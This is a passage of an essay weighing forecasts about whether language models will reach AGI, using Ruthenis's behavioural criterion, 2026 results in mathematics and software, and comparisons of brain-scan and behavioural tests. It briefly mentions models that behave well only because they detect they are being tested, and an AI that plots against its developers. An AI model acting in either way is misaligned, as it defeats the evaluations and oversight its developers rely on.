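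The effect on the forecast would be small in any case. Suppose developers have a 60 per cent chance of aligning a powerful system if it shares human concepts and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't. A scan that raised the estimated probability of shared concepts from 50 to 75 per cent would raise their estimated chance of success by 2.5 points. Carlsmith instead recommends experiments that train a model in a particular way or alter its internals, then test how it behaves in new situations. He thinks this could become a reliable science, provided researchers first rule out models that behave well only because they detect that they are being tested.

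### What Ruthenis said would change his mind

Ruthenis's own test, from the 2023 thread, concerns behaviour. A user asks an AI to write analytical software, and the AI runs into a mathematical problem that nobody has solved. To pass, it must recognise the problem, work out how to approach it, and derive new theory, solving further problems as they arise, rather than invent a false answer or borrow the nearest known method. Ideally it also designs its own checks. It should end up with several layers of new concepts, each built on the last, and software about as good as a human programmer would have produced.

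Ruthenis required this to happen routinely, in most fields, and with about as little effort from the user as it took to get a graduate-level essay from GPT-4. The AI also had to be similar to current models and have the same safety properties. An AI that did the mathematics but also plotted against its developers would not count against his prediction, because he expects the two abilities to appear together.

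Ruthenis insisted that the AI work alone because people can supply the intelligence without noticing. If a program printed random text and trillions of people pressed a button until a valid proof appeared, the process would eventually produce new mathematics, but all the judgement would come from the people who recognised the proofs. Ruthenis thinks people do a milder version of this when they choose a problem for a language model and pick out its best answer.

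*A Bear Case* predicted that language models would be useful tools by the 2030s but would not become AGI. It also predicted that training on tasks with checkable answers would bring little improvement on other tasks, that software agents would keep breaking down on complex programs, and that reports of AI systems innovating by themselves would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. A different approach would probably arrive in the 2030s, with the missing insights roughly 5 to 15 years away. The forecast was that AI would probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, so success on it would not be a surprise. But the other predictions might no longer hold if AI "solved" mathematics as a whole, which *A Bear Case* described as unlikely.

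A reader complained that the evidence Ruthenis said would change his mind amounted to AGI itself, with no intermediate steps. Another replied that people have often wrongly assumed that a task, such as chess, requires general intelligence, so the tests that remain are bound to be close to AGI. This is a fair defence, but anyone who relies on such tests may get no warning until shortly before AGI arrives.

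### AI results in mathematics and software in 2026

Several results from 2026 weaken the case for these forecasts. In March, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted a note by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had just learned that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had solved an open problem he had worked on for several weeks. Knuth said he would have to revise his opinion of generative AI. His note is good evidence that the solution is right, since he knew the problem well and didn't build the model. But a person had chosen the problem, and Knuth didn't say in the quoted remark how much guidance the model received.

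An OpenAI model also disproved something that the mathematician Paul Erdős had believed. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* argues that this differs in kind from earlier AI discoveries because mathematicians can verify the result, it is not trivial, people had tried the problem and failed, and the model worked autonomously and was not built for the problem. The article relies on reports for the claims about the model. If those reports are accurate, the result counts against Ruthenis's prediction that such claims would prove misleading.

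In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main results had not advanced in at least a decade. It said each solution had cost less than $2,000 at the token prices of one of its existing models. The solutions came with versions in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so anyone can check the reasoning. A human still has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the original problem. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. He also mentioned an Anthropic project in which Claude found weaknesses in cryptography. The prompts reminded Claude that the researchers were "not looking for low hanging fruit", so people were still guiding the search.

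Some of the evidence about software comes from outside the companies. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI systems can often complete huge software projects if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. The author expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at tasks of this kind that take people years or even decades. This is some evidence against Ruthenis's claim that agents break down on complex programs. In September 2025, he also said that language models might become transformative within the decade if they could handle tasks longer than a month. But he expected the most progress on tasks with checkable answers, and the software he described in 2023 also requires new ideas.

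These reports each cover only part of his criterion. The mathematics involves unsolved problems, but people chose them in advance. The software projects are long but don't require new theory. To meet the criterion, one system would have to routinely do both in a single project. Some sceptics also expect AI to solve many problems by working through the consequences of known concepts, and say that inventing useful new ones would be a much stronger sign of general intelligence. Ruthenis's demand for layers of new concepts reflects a similar view. He never said how much mathematics AI would have to solve before his exception applied.

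Other forecasters have already changed their estimates. The Redwood author raised the probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30. A change of that size corresponds to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 to 1, compared with 1.67 to 1 for the scan with a doubtful bridging assumption. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

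### Brain data and behavioural tests compared

Behavioural tests can be far more decisive than scans. Suppose that language models have a 5 per cent chance of meeting Ruthenis's criterion within some agreed period if they need a new core algorithm, and a 50 per cent chance if they don't. Success would favour the view that no new algorithm is needed by 10 to 1, raising a 50 per cent belief in that view to 91 per cent. Failure would favour Ruthenis's view by only 1.9 to 1, because capable models might need longer. Researchers can also run these tests on private models through the companies' ordinary services.

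Behaviour is less useful for finding out how a system works. A model may solve a problem because it saw a similar one in training, and outsiders seldom know what the training data contained. A large enough version of Ruthenis's flowchart would pass any behavioural test. Comparing a model's internal activity with brain activity at least examines the mechanism, though, as we have seen, many things other than a shared mechanism can produce a match.

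Researchers could test mechanism more cheaply, without a scanner, by checking one of his claims. He argues that a language model may solve one problem and fail at a very similar one, even when anyone who could solve the first could also solve the second. Researchers could write such pairs, confirm with volunteers that people who solve one nearly always solve the other, and give the pairs to each new model. If the gap between people and models persisted as models improved, that would support his view that models' knowledge consists of many separate points in the space of problems. If the gap closed, including on newly written pairs, his view would be much harder to defend.

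Brain studies may also be too slow for the forecasts they are meant to inform. If Kokotajlo's median forecast is right, AI will have taken over software engineering at the leading companies before either draft test reaches its deadline.
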